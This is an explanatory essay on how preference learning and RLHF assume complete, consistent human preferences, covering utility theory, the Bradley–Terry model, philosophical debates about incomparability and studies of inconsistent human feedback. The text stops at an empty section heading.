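# Learning human preferences that are incomplete and inconsistent: partial preferences in AI alignment

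## How AI systems learn a utility function from human comparisons

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system estimates what people want from the choices and comparisons they make. It plays a large part in AI alignment, the project of making AI systems reliably act according to human values, because nobody knows how to write those values as a program. Instead, developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit a numerical score to the answers. They then use this score to train the system.

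This procedure assumes that each person can rank any two options, and that these rankings are consistent enough to be recorded with one number per option. But people often have no ranking of two options, or have several rankings that conflict. One response, from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, is to start instead from partial preferences, which are judgments that one situation is better than another in some respect while the rest of the world stays within its normal range.

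### Preferences, rankings and numbers

A preference relation is the record of which options a person ranks at least as high as which others. Two more familiar notions follow from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. A person prefers A to B if she ranks A at least as high as B and does not rank B at least as high as A. She is indifferent between them if she ranks each at least as high as the other. (If she does neither, A and B are incomparable for her, which is a different thing from a tie.)

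A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, they either prefer one or find the two equally good. Economists and decision theorists usually assume completeness, but everyday choices seldom require it. For example, if someone must pick one of five objects and knows she prefers the first to all the others, she doesn't need to rank the other four.

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can fail. A shopper looks at three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other balls seem equal to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Each preference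 is sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The ordering of numbers is complete, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It is also transitive, so a sequence of numbers cannot keep rising and return to its start. A utility function can therefore reproduce a preference relation exactly only if that relation is also complete and transitive. In this simple form, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking as scores of 1, 50 and 51.

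In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to get the distances between options as well as their order. Their theorem makes four assumptions about a person's preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third is continuity, which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B. The fourth is independence, which means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. If all four hold, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and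 a unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

To measure a person's utilities, we assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For any intermediate outcome, we ask her what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be exactly as good as getting the intermediate one for certain. If she answers 60%, the intermediate outcome has a utility of 0.6.

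But suppose she takes the certain outcome whenever the chance is below 40%, takes the gamble whenever it is above 80%, and has no answer in between. Then no single number is right. Karni and Vierø (2020) measure this kind of gap in *Comparative Incompleteness*. For a given lottery, they find all the certain sums of money that a person cannot rank against it. The degree of incompleteness at that lottery is the difference between the highest and lowest of these sums. With complete preferences, the range shrinks to one sum and the measure is zero.

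Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, had doubts about completeness themselves. In a passage quoted by Karni and Vierø, they wrote that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for a person who can neither say which of two alternatives she prefers nor call them equally desirable. The game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought several of the axioms describe real people badly, but he also found completeness hard to accept as a standard for how people ought to choose.

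Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, then rebuilt the theory without that axiom. In his version, if a person prefers A to B, A still gets the higher number. But A may also get the higher number when her preferences leave the two unranked, and nobody can tell which is the case from one utility function alone.

People's preferences can be incomplete even when the choice is important. Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between two treatments, one offering 20 more years of life at 70% quality and the other 15 years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality favors the first treatment, 14 to 13.5, but the patient may be unable to rank them.

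### From comparisons to a reward model

The best-known application of these ideas in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first version of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the standard three-step procedure to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2022.

After its initial training on internet text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers until it reliably answers questions. Next, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, whose scores for answers serve as an estimated utility function. The language model then writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each one,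 and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers have to limit this optimization because the score only approximates what people want, and a language model that optimizes it too hard starts to give worse answers.

Comparisons are useful because many requests have no correct answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert compared short poems that two chatbots wrote about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is right or wrong in the way that an answer to "Who is president of the United States?" is. A reader can still pick one, and must do so in the usual forced-choice format, which does not allow "I can't decide" as a reply.

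To turn picks into scores, developers need a formula that links the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks x over y is the strength of x divided by the sum of both strengths. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score u, the same formula becomes

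P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

which is the logistic function of u(x) − u(y), an S-shaped curve that converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

Say the first goldfish poem has a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a reader will pick the first poem 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

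Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. If the first poem scores 2 and the second scores 1, the penalty is about 0.31 when the reader chose the first and 1.31 when she chose the second. The program then changes the reward model's parameters to lower the average penalty. If 73 readers in 100 choose the first poem, a score difference of about 1 gives the lowest average penalty.

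The distances between scores therefore come from how often people's picks disagree, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they come from the gambles a person would accept. If readers always chose the same one of two poems, their picks would show which poem ranks higher but not by how much, and the fitting procedure, unless constrained, would push the two scores apart without limit.

RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training. Lambert describes it alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where no one's preference is needed. Some developers also skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both RLHF and direct preference optimization rely on the assumption that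 a reward or utility function models human preferences well, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

### Where completeness and consistency enter

The assumption that human preferences are complete first enters through the questions put to the expert. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that researchers who learn from comparisons assume the expert can always supply a label, either a preference or at most a declaration of indifference. When an expert declines to choose, researchers commonly attribute this to irrationality and discard the pair. Drago and colleagues think this wastes information. If one way of driving a car is faster and another is safer, an expert who will not rank them has shown where two objectives conflict.

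The formula introduces completeness a second time. Because every answer has a score, the formula gives a prediction for every pair of answers, including pairs that no one has compared and pairs that someone tried to compare and gave up on. The Bradley–Terry model has no value that represents the absence of a ranking. A score difference of zero represents a tie.

A reasonable defence of this approach is that many economists define a preference as what a person chooses or is disposed to choose. Under that definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, completeness holds automatically as long as the person must choose something. If a preference is instead a judgment that one option is better, completeness is again in doubt. The defence seems fine for the goldfish poems, where people only wanted a pick. It is weaker for alignment, because a forced choice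 shows which of the two treatments the patient picked, while acting on her values requires knowing whether she judged that treatment better.

The Bradley–Terry model treats inconsistency as random noise. Suppose a reader picks the first poem on Monday and the second on Tuesday. Under the model, her preferences neither changed nor conflicted. The poems' hidden scores stayed at 2 and 1, which gave the second poem a 27% chance of being picked each time, and she happened to pick it on Tuesday.

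AI researchers often use a more general version of the same idea, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. (The Bradley–Terry model is the case of two options with β equal to 1.) Whatever the value of β, the person in this model has a complete and consistent utility function, and only her choices are unreliable.

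With enough data, noise of this kind averages out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also depart from the model in systematic ways. For example, the wording of a question sways them, as does the first number they see, and collecting more answers to the same badly worded question does not cancel its effect. Lambert adds that a rater's preferences can shift over a long labelling session, although the standard method treats each label as independent of the last. Cycles conflict with the model more obviously. The three score differences around the shopper's cycle of boxes must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and any set of scores must treat at least one of her three preferences as a mistake or a tie.

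Lambert writes that, in theory, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies building functions of this sort. But the theorem applies only to people whose preferences satisfy its axioms, and the training procedure doesn't check whether they do. A reward model trained on labels that people chose by tossing coins would still give every answer a score. So being able to train a reward model is no evidence that the people who supplied the labels had a utility function.

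The method is still useful. The Bradley–Terry formula is an approximation, but Lambert judges that it often works well in RLHF, and many people use chatbots trained with it. If a person has a settled ranking but expresses it carelessly, more comparisons bring the scores closer to that ranking. But if she has no complete and consistent ranking, the scores have nothing to approximate, and it is an open question what the system should learn from her instead.

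## Having no preference, being indifferent and not knowing

A person who declines to choose between two options may have no ranking of them, but she may also consider them tied, need more facts, or never have been asked before. A system that learns from her answers has to tell these cases apart. A utility function can record a tie, more facts can help if she lacks them, and another question can help if she has never been asked, but none of these helps if she has no ranking.

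Two options are incomparable for a person who neither ranks them nor finds them equally good. Philosophers often call such options "incommensurable". The standard example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying home to look after his elderly mother, and he found neither option better.

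The student's difficulty does not seem to come from missing facts. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) supposes that the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard because the student would not know how to weigh two such different values. By contrast, a diner who can't choose between two restaurants because she hasn't seen the menus will choose once she reads them.

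Having no preference also differs from having one that nobody has asked about. Someone who loves the sea and hates the cold may never have compared a week in Crete with a week in Greenland, but she would immediately pick Crete if asked. A record of her past comparisons would be blank both for that pair and for any pair she had tried and failed to rank, and asking her would fill in only the first kind of blank.

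### The small improvement argument

Incomparability is harder to tell from indifference, since in both cases the person prefers neither option. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two envelopes that each hold $20 will prefer whichever one is raised to $21. Sartre's student doesn't seem to be like this. If the Free French offered him a slightly more useful post, he could see that it was better than the original and still be unable to choose between it and staying with his mother.

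Decision theorists have discussed versions of this argument since the 1950s, and in the 1980s the philosopher Joseph Raz brought it into ethics. It has three premises:

1. The student prefers neither joining nor staying.
2. He prefers joining in the more useful post to joining in the original one.
3. He does not prefer joining in the more useful post to staying.

If he were indifferent between joining and staying, any option he preferred to joining would also be one he preferred to staying. But he prefers the more useful post to joining and does not prefer it to staying, so he is not indifferent. Since he also prefers neither joining nor staying to the other, the two are incomparable for him.

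The second premise is the safest, because the two posts differ in only one respect.

The first premise could be false without the student noticing. Perhaps he slightly prefers staying but can't detect this preference. The more useful post might then fail to win him over because the improvement is too small to outweigh that preference. One way to check is to try larger improvements to each option in turn. Suppose he remains undecided when joining becomes much better, and also when staying becomes much better instead. If he has a hidden utility function, the preferences he is overlooking in those two cases must add up to the total of the two improvements. At least one of them is therefore half that total or more, which makes it harder to overlook than a slight preference.

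In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) challenge how the premises fit together. They imagine the head of a hiring committee who says that two candidates have equally good CVs. A pedant asks whether one more class taught would have put one candidate ahead of the other. They suggest that the question seems silly because people often use "equally good" coarsely, for things that are roughly level. When someone points out a small difference, people switch to a finer standard. If the student uses the coarse standard when he says that he prefers neither option, and the fine one when he compares the two posts, there may be no single standard on which all three premises are true. This seems plausible for small improvements, but less so if he remains undecided after large ones.

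The argument also assumes that someone who prefers the better post to joining, and is indifferent between joining and staying, must prefer the better post to staying. This is a standard requirement of rationality, but real people may violate it. The shopper whose preferences among three boxes of ornaments form a cycle violates a similar rule. So when someone fails the small improvement test, her preferences may be inconsistent rather than incomplete, and a single test can't show which.

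### Four readings of the student's case

Philosophers who accept that the student's case is not an ordinary tie disagree about what it is. Most of them discuss whether one option is *better* than the other, rather than whether someone prefers it, but each interpretation has a version that applies to preferences.

Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better and they are not equally good, which for Raz means that they cannot be compared. On this reading, the person has nothing further to discover about how the careers rank.

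Ruth Chang thinks that such options can be compared. Her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang, 1997), denied that any valuable things are incomparable and argued for a broader idea of comparison. She holds that besides better, worse and equally good there is a fourth relation, "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small step could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones. If no step does, Mozart is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.

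Chang's argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) objects that her argument may go wrong in the same way, and that this would explain why her claim about small steps seems so plausible.

People can also have a preference between two things that are on a par. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. One person could then have a definite preference for Mozart while another reasonably preferred Michelangelo.

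John Broome thinks that cases like the student's are vague. His chapter in Andersson and Herlitz (2022), *Value Incommensurability*, starts with colours. Some colours are definitely redder than a given reddish orange and some are definitely not, but there are borderline cases in between. Broome then imagines a range of versions of joining the Free French. At the top, the journey is easy and the student will contribute a lot, so joining is definitely better than staying. At the bottom, the journey is very dangerous and will probably fail, so staying is definitely better. Neither is definitely better in the zone between them. We could make "better" precise by drawing a line somewhere in that zone, but the meaning of the word doesn't determine where. A small improvement to an option in the zone usually doesn't make it definitely better, because the option stays in the zone.

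Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of incomparability. His argument relied on the collapsing principle. Suppose X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y isn't better than X. According to the principle, Y is then definitely better than X. Broome now accepts a counterexample by Luke Elson, about a traveller who prefers large countries to all others and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. For this traveller, Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, while France might count as better. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large.

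Broome still defends the vagueness reading on other grounds, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. As we move up the range, joining seems to get steadily closer to being better than staying. Vagueness explains this, because a higher version of joining is better than staying under more of the possible ways of drawing the line. If options in the middle of the range were definitely not better than, worse than or equal to staying, this progress would seem to stop there.

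On the last reading, either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but the student can't find out which. Wang describes this as a minority view among philosophers. It matters for preference learning because, if the student has a hidden ranking, better questions might in principle reveal it. If his preferences are vague instead, several precise rankings fit him equally well, which is one reason to represent a person with a set of utility functions.

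### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues argue that incomparability is impossible for anything that can be good to some degree. Part of their evidence is how people reason in ordinary language. Almost anyone would conclude from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's paper is better. But if the two papers could be incomparable, the first statement might be true and the conclusion false. The same inference seems valid for "healthy", "interesting" and even made-up adjectives, and they think the best explanation is that things are always comparable in any quality they have to some degree.

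They also argue from a principle that is hard to deny, that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Their argument uses a long series of careers as a clarinettist, each paying $10 a year more than the last. Anyone persuaded by Raz's example should accept that, for any two neighbours in the series, some legal career is incomparable with both. But somewhere in the series, a career that isn't good comes just before one that is. If the legal career that is supposed to be incomparable with these two is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't. If it isn't good, the good clarinet career is better. Either way, it is comparable with one of the two.

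A defender of incomparability could say that the gaps close at the line between good careers and the rest. But the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and any other grade, so the gaps would have to close at those lines too. Dorr and colleagues think this would be arbitrary, since the trade-offs between music and law look much the same everywhere.

The other way out is to deny that a good thing is always better than one that isn't good. Someone who denies this might say that the principle seems obvious only because people think of clear cases rather than borderline ones. Dorr and colleagues reply that general statements of the principle also sound right, such as "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy." Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) answers the arguments that rest on this principle and maintains that incomparability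 is still possible.

The student insists that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. Dorr and colleagues compare him to someone who says that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either. The speaker means only that the man is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. This explains some cases well, but it doesn't follow that it explains them all. "Incomparable" could have both borderline and clear cases, just as "bald" does.

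It is also hard to believe that there is always one correct way to weigh a life in music against a life in law. Dorr and colleagues answer that this is no stranger than another claim they accept, that a single cent can make the difference between a good career and one that isn't good.

The argument so far is about which things are better, and a person's preferences might have gaps even if goodness had none. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) extend the argument to preferences in *Consequences of comparability*. They hold that to prefer one thing to another is to like it more. It sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it, and in Irish the natural way to say "I prefer tea" is "tea is better with me". If "like more" leaves no gaps, everyone has complete preferences, even irrational people. On this view, when we seem to have no preference between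 two kinds of food for dinner, we either have one or are indifferent, without knowing it.

If preferring is liking more, it also follows that nobody's preferences can form a cycle, because nothing can be liked more than itself. The shopper with the three boxes would then be impossible too. Dorr and colleagues know that most theorists think irrational people can have cyclic preferences. They advise anyone who can't believe that all preferences are complete to question the link between preferring and liking more, instead of their claim about comparisons.

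That link does seem to be the weakest part of the argument. Many philosophers think that preferring an option means judging it to be better, and the student could easily fail to make that judgment. Dorr and colleagues object that "I prefer vanilla, although I'm not sure it's better" makes perfect sense. Their point is fair for ice cream, but less clearly so for the student, who was trying to work out which option was better. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, a ranking that a person can't detect is little help to a system that learns by asking her.

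### Why a trade-off is not yet a gap

The student's options involve a trade-off, because joining is better for the fight and staying is better for his mother. But a trade-off between values doesn't always make options incomparable. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Preventing the Holocaust isn't better on every value, since it means going without the cake, but nobody finds the choice hard.

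Incomparability is a relation between options, and having several values makes it possible but does not guarantee it. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend against recent counterexamples the principle that an option is better overall if it is better on one value and at least as good on all the others. If each option is better on some value, the principle does not apply, and the person may prefer one of them, be indifferent, or have no ranking.

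Wang illustrates this with fruit. A shopper compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle has more of both fruits. She may still prefer one, or she may be exactly indifferent, in which case adding an orange to either bundle would make her prefer it. If she has no preference and an extra orange doesn't give her one, the bundles are incomparable for her. The numbers of apples and oranges are the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

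Software that pursues several objectives has this problem. One common method multiplies the score on each objective by a weight and adds up the results, which always produces a winner or a tie. Another lists the options that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no available option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. In both the Holocaust choice and the student's choice, two options would be on that list. Wang concludes that neither method can detect incomparability.

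The same caution applies to the expert who will not rank a faster way of driving against a safer one. Her refusal suggests a conflict between speed and safety, but people can rank options despite such a conflict. Most would readily rank a safer route above one that saved a second and doubled the risk of a crash.

Regret is not a reliable sign of a gap either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, someone takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate. She clearly prefers the vanilla but may still miss the chocolate, because vanilla doesn't replace it. Gaps can occur even when little is at stake. Wang can't rank a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, against one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, and is content to pick one arbitrarily.

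### Why human preferences might have gaps

The most common explanation for gaps in preference is that people care about several things that don't reduce to one. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin suggested that different kinds of liberty may conflict as absolute values with no common measure. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick had argued that morality and self-interest rest on separate principles, with no shared scale for weighing them. Having several values isn't enough to create a gap, as the cake example shows, but it does explain how gaps could arise when each option has a large advantage over the other and neither advantage is overwhelming.

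Raz adds that some relationships partly consist in refusing to make certain comparisons. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is because having a companion partly consists in treating companionship and money as incomparable. He does not mean that companionship is worth more than money, since then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a problem for a theory of value, but it is much less of one for a theory of preferences, because we already expect preferences to differ between people.

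The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that some comparisons have no point. Nobody needs a complete ranking of all works of art, and she thinks trying to produce one would be foolish and boring. Chang replies that people sometimes have to make such comparisons. A museum that can afford only one of two paintings, for instance, has to compare them. Anderson's argument therefore works better as an explanation of why people haven't formed many preferences than as proof that they couldn't.

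Unfamiliar situations are another likely source of gaps in preferences. People form many of their preferences about food, work and friends by living with the alternatives. Hardly anyone has had reason to compare a society in which people live for 500 years and rarely have children with one in which they live for 80 years and have large families. A person's existing preferences may not settle this question at all, whereas her choice between Crete and Greenland follows from tastes she already has. If pressed for an answer, she may make one up on the spot, and a different wording of the question might have led her to the opposite answer.

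## Inconsistent preferences and the evidence from human feedback

A person's preferences are incomplete when the person has no ranking of some options, and inconsistent when the person's rankings conflict. The two are easy to confuse because someone who must choose between two options they don't rank may give conflicting answers.

### Kinds of inconsistency

The shopper whose preferences among three boxes of ornaments form a cycle has no gap, because she has a preference about every pair. (A group can also vote in a cycle when every member is consistent, which is a separate problem.)

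Forced choices can make missing preferences look cyclic. Suppose Sartre's student has no preference between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, even in a more useful post, but must pick one option from each pair. He picks joining over staying, and then staying over joining in the more useful post. He also picks the more useful post over the original one, and this is the only pick that expresses a preference. Together, the three picks form a cycle.

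Preferences can also reverse when someone answers the same question again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical doctor who wants to share medical resources equally between hospitals on one day and to treat as many patients as possible on the next. If nothing relevant has changed, we don't know which policy she prefers, if either. But she may have had a definite ranking on each day, in which case her preference between the policies wasn't missing on either day. She may also have changed her mind for a good reason, in which case there is nothing wrong with her preferences.

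Answers can depend on the wording of a question or the method of asking. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, which means the same thing. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate each option. Such a person has conflicting rankings under the two methods, whereas someone with a gap in her preferences would report no ranking under either if she were free to say so.

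A person's desires can also conflict with the desires she endorses. Someone trying to quit smoking may want a cigarette more than she wants to go without, and wish she didn't. Both attitudes are definite, and asking her again may not change either one. It is unclear which of them a system should treat as her preference, and experiments that record only people's choices can't answer this.

### What a changed answer can mean

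When a reader picks one goldfish poem on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the Bradley–Terry model treats the change as random error around a fixed preference. Some recent work on unreliable feedback refines this idea without giving it up. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, assume that people have true preferences which cognitive biases can hide. They use a language model to estimate the probability D that a bias influenced a given answer, and then set the reliability parameter β for that answer to

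β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around that point. An answer that probably reflects a bias then has little effect on the reward model.

Horter and colleagues test their method on problems that have a right answer. In one famous problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be correct, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so it makes sense to discount the answer. But the laws of probability don't determine which goldfish poem the reader should prefer, so calling one of her answers an error needs some other justification.

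Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* about comparisons judged by several people. They infer a "latent true preference" for each comparison, giving more weight to people who seem reliable, but describe it as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer. They drop comparisons where the inferred preference is a tie, because their training method needs a winner.

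The reader may also have had no preference until someone asked. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked for them, from whatever considerations stand out at the time. The reader may notice the rhymes on Monday and the joke on Tuesday, and sincerely prefer a different poem each day. Her answers are still some evidence that she cares about both rhymes and jokes.

She may also have no attitude to the poems, and answer only because someone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, trace the idea of such "non-attitudes" to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. People without an attitude answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes dramatically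 when a survey includes "I don't know" as an option.

More answers would average out random errors, but they can't reveal a preference that the reader didn't have. If she constructs a preference each time she is asked, the result depends on what the questions happened to draw her attention to. If she has no attitude, a long series of answers only measures how she guesses.

People who construct a preference when asked, like people who have no attitude at all, have no preference before the question arrives, though constructing one may give them a preference for a moment. Sartre's student is a somewhat different case, because he had thought hard about his options and cared a great deal about both.

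### Different scores for the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues think that much of the data used in RLHF doesn't record genuine preferences. Their evidence comes from two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two very similar items, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). That figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because in about half of the 136 cases the chatbot's two answers were not identical, so a consistent person could have scored them differently.

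The clearest cases are the 44 in which the person, the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion about the task, and one to a real preference that was not yet settled. In one of the constructed-preference cases, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

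These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also relied on their own judgment of the content to classify the cases, calling a case a non-attitude partly because they could think of no plausible preference about, say, a greeting. Inconsistencies about greetings were therefore almost certain to count as non-attitudes.

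PluriHarms compares people's ratings of three pairs of prompts that it treats as equivalent in meaning. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to surface wording. But the person may have mistaken the second request for an ordinary engineering question, in which case their view about sabotage may have been stable.

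Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistencies, since they persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also don't seem to cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated harm 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the consistent raters may not have been better judges, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

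### Asking again after a few days

Scores are harder to repeat than choices, because a person can use a scale differently on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how often people repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where only one answer drew on stored information about them. They could call one answer much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases (51 of 75). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) where it had been slight.

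This sample is too small to show much. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would match at least 17 of 29 earlier picks about 23% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate among slight preferences runs from about 41% to 74%. Even that range assumes the 29 comparisons are independent, although they came from at most ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. Because a second answer of "about the same" counted as a mismatch, some mismatches may not be reversals.

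*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the strong preferences to build and test its reward model. This gives a cleaner signal but discards the comparisons in which gaps are most likely.

Boerstler and colleagues ran longer tests on a harder kind of question, asking which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, each time in a different layout. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their own most common answer about 99% of the time on the three easy repeated questions and 86% to 88% on the three controversial ones. In one controversial case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, compared with 20 for the second, and had more elderly dependents. The second had waited longer and would be able to work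 more hours. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

These changes don't look like slips. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and gave them the option to go back, which they used less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one question.

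Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar test with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that some people relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. These people may have been getting tired, in which case a system should learn from their early answers, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

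### Changing the interface

The people in these tests answered the same question each time. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed what people saw. They taught participants a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, so the goals stayed the same when the interface changed.

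When the screen showed the points each route had earned, people's choices followed those points more closely than a control group's did. When it showed how far each route fell short of the best possible play, their choices followed that shortfall instead. Each group had about 40 people, and both effects were statistically significant. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards the points earned. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. With nine people per question, the size of these effects is uncertain.

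People may have had clear preferences throughout. "Which path do you prefer?" could refer to the points earned so far or to how well the vehicle was driving, and the display suggested one interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about the word "helpful", which some annotators take to mean informative and others emotionally supportive. An annotator could apply her own meaning consistently for months, so a repeat test would not reveal the misunderstanding.

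Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose using these effects to bring people's answers closer to the formula that a learning system assumes. In their game, this often improved the learned reward function, which they could check because they had set the true rewards themselves. Researchers can't check a reward function learned from real preferences this way, so a good fit might show only that people had learned to give answers that match the formula.

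### Choices that people did not make

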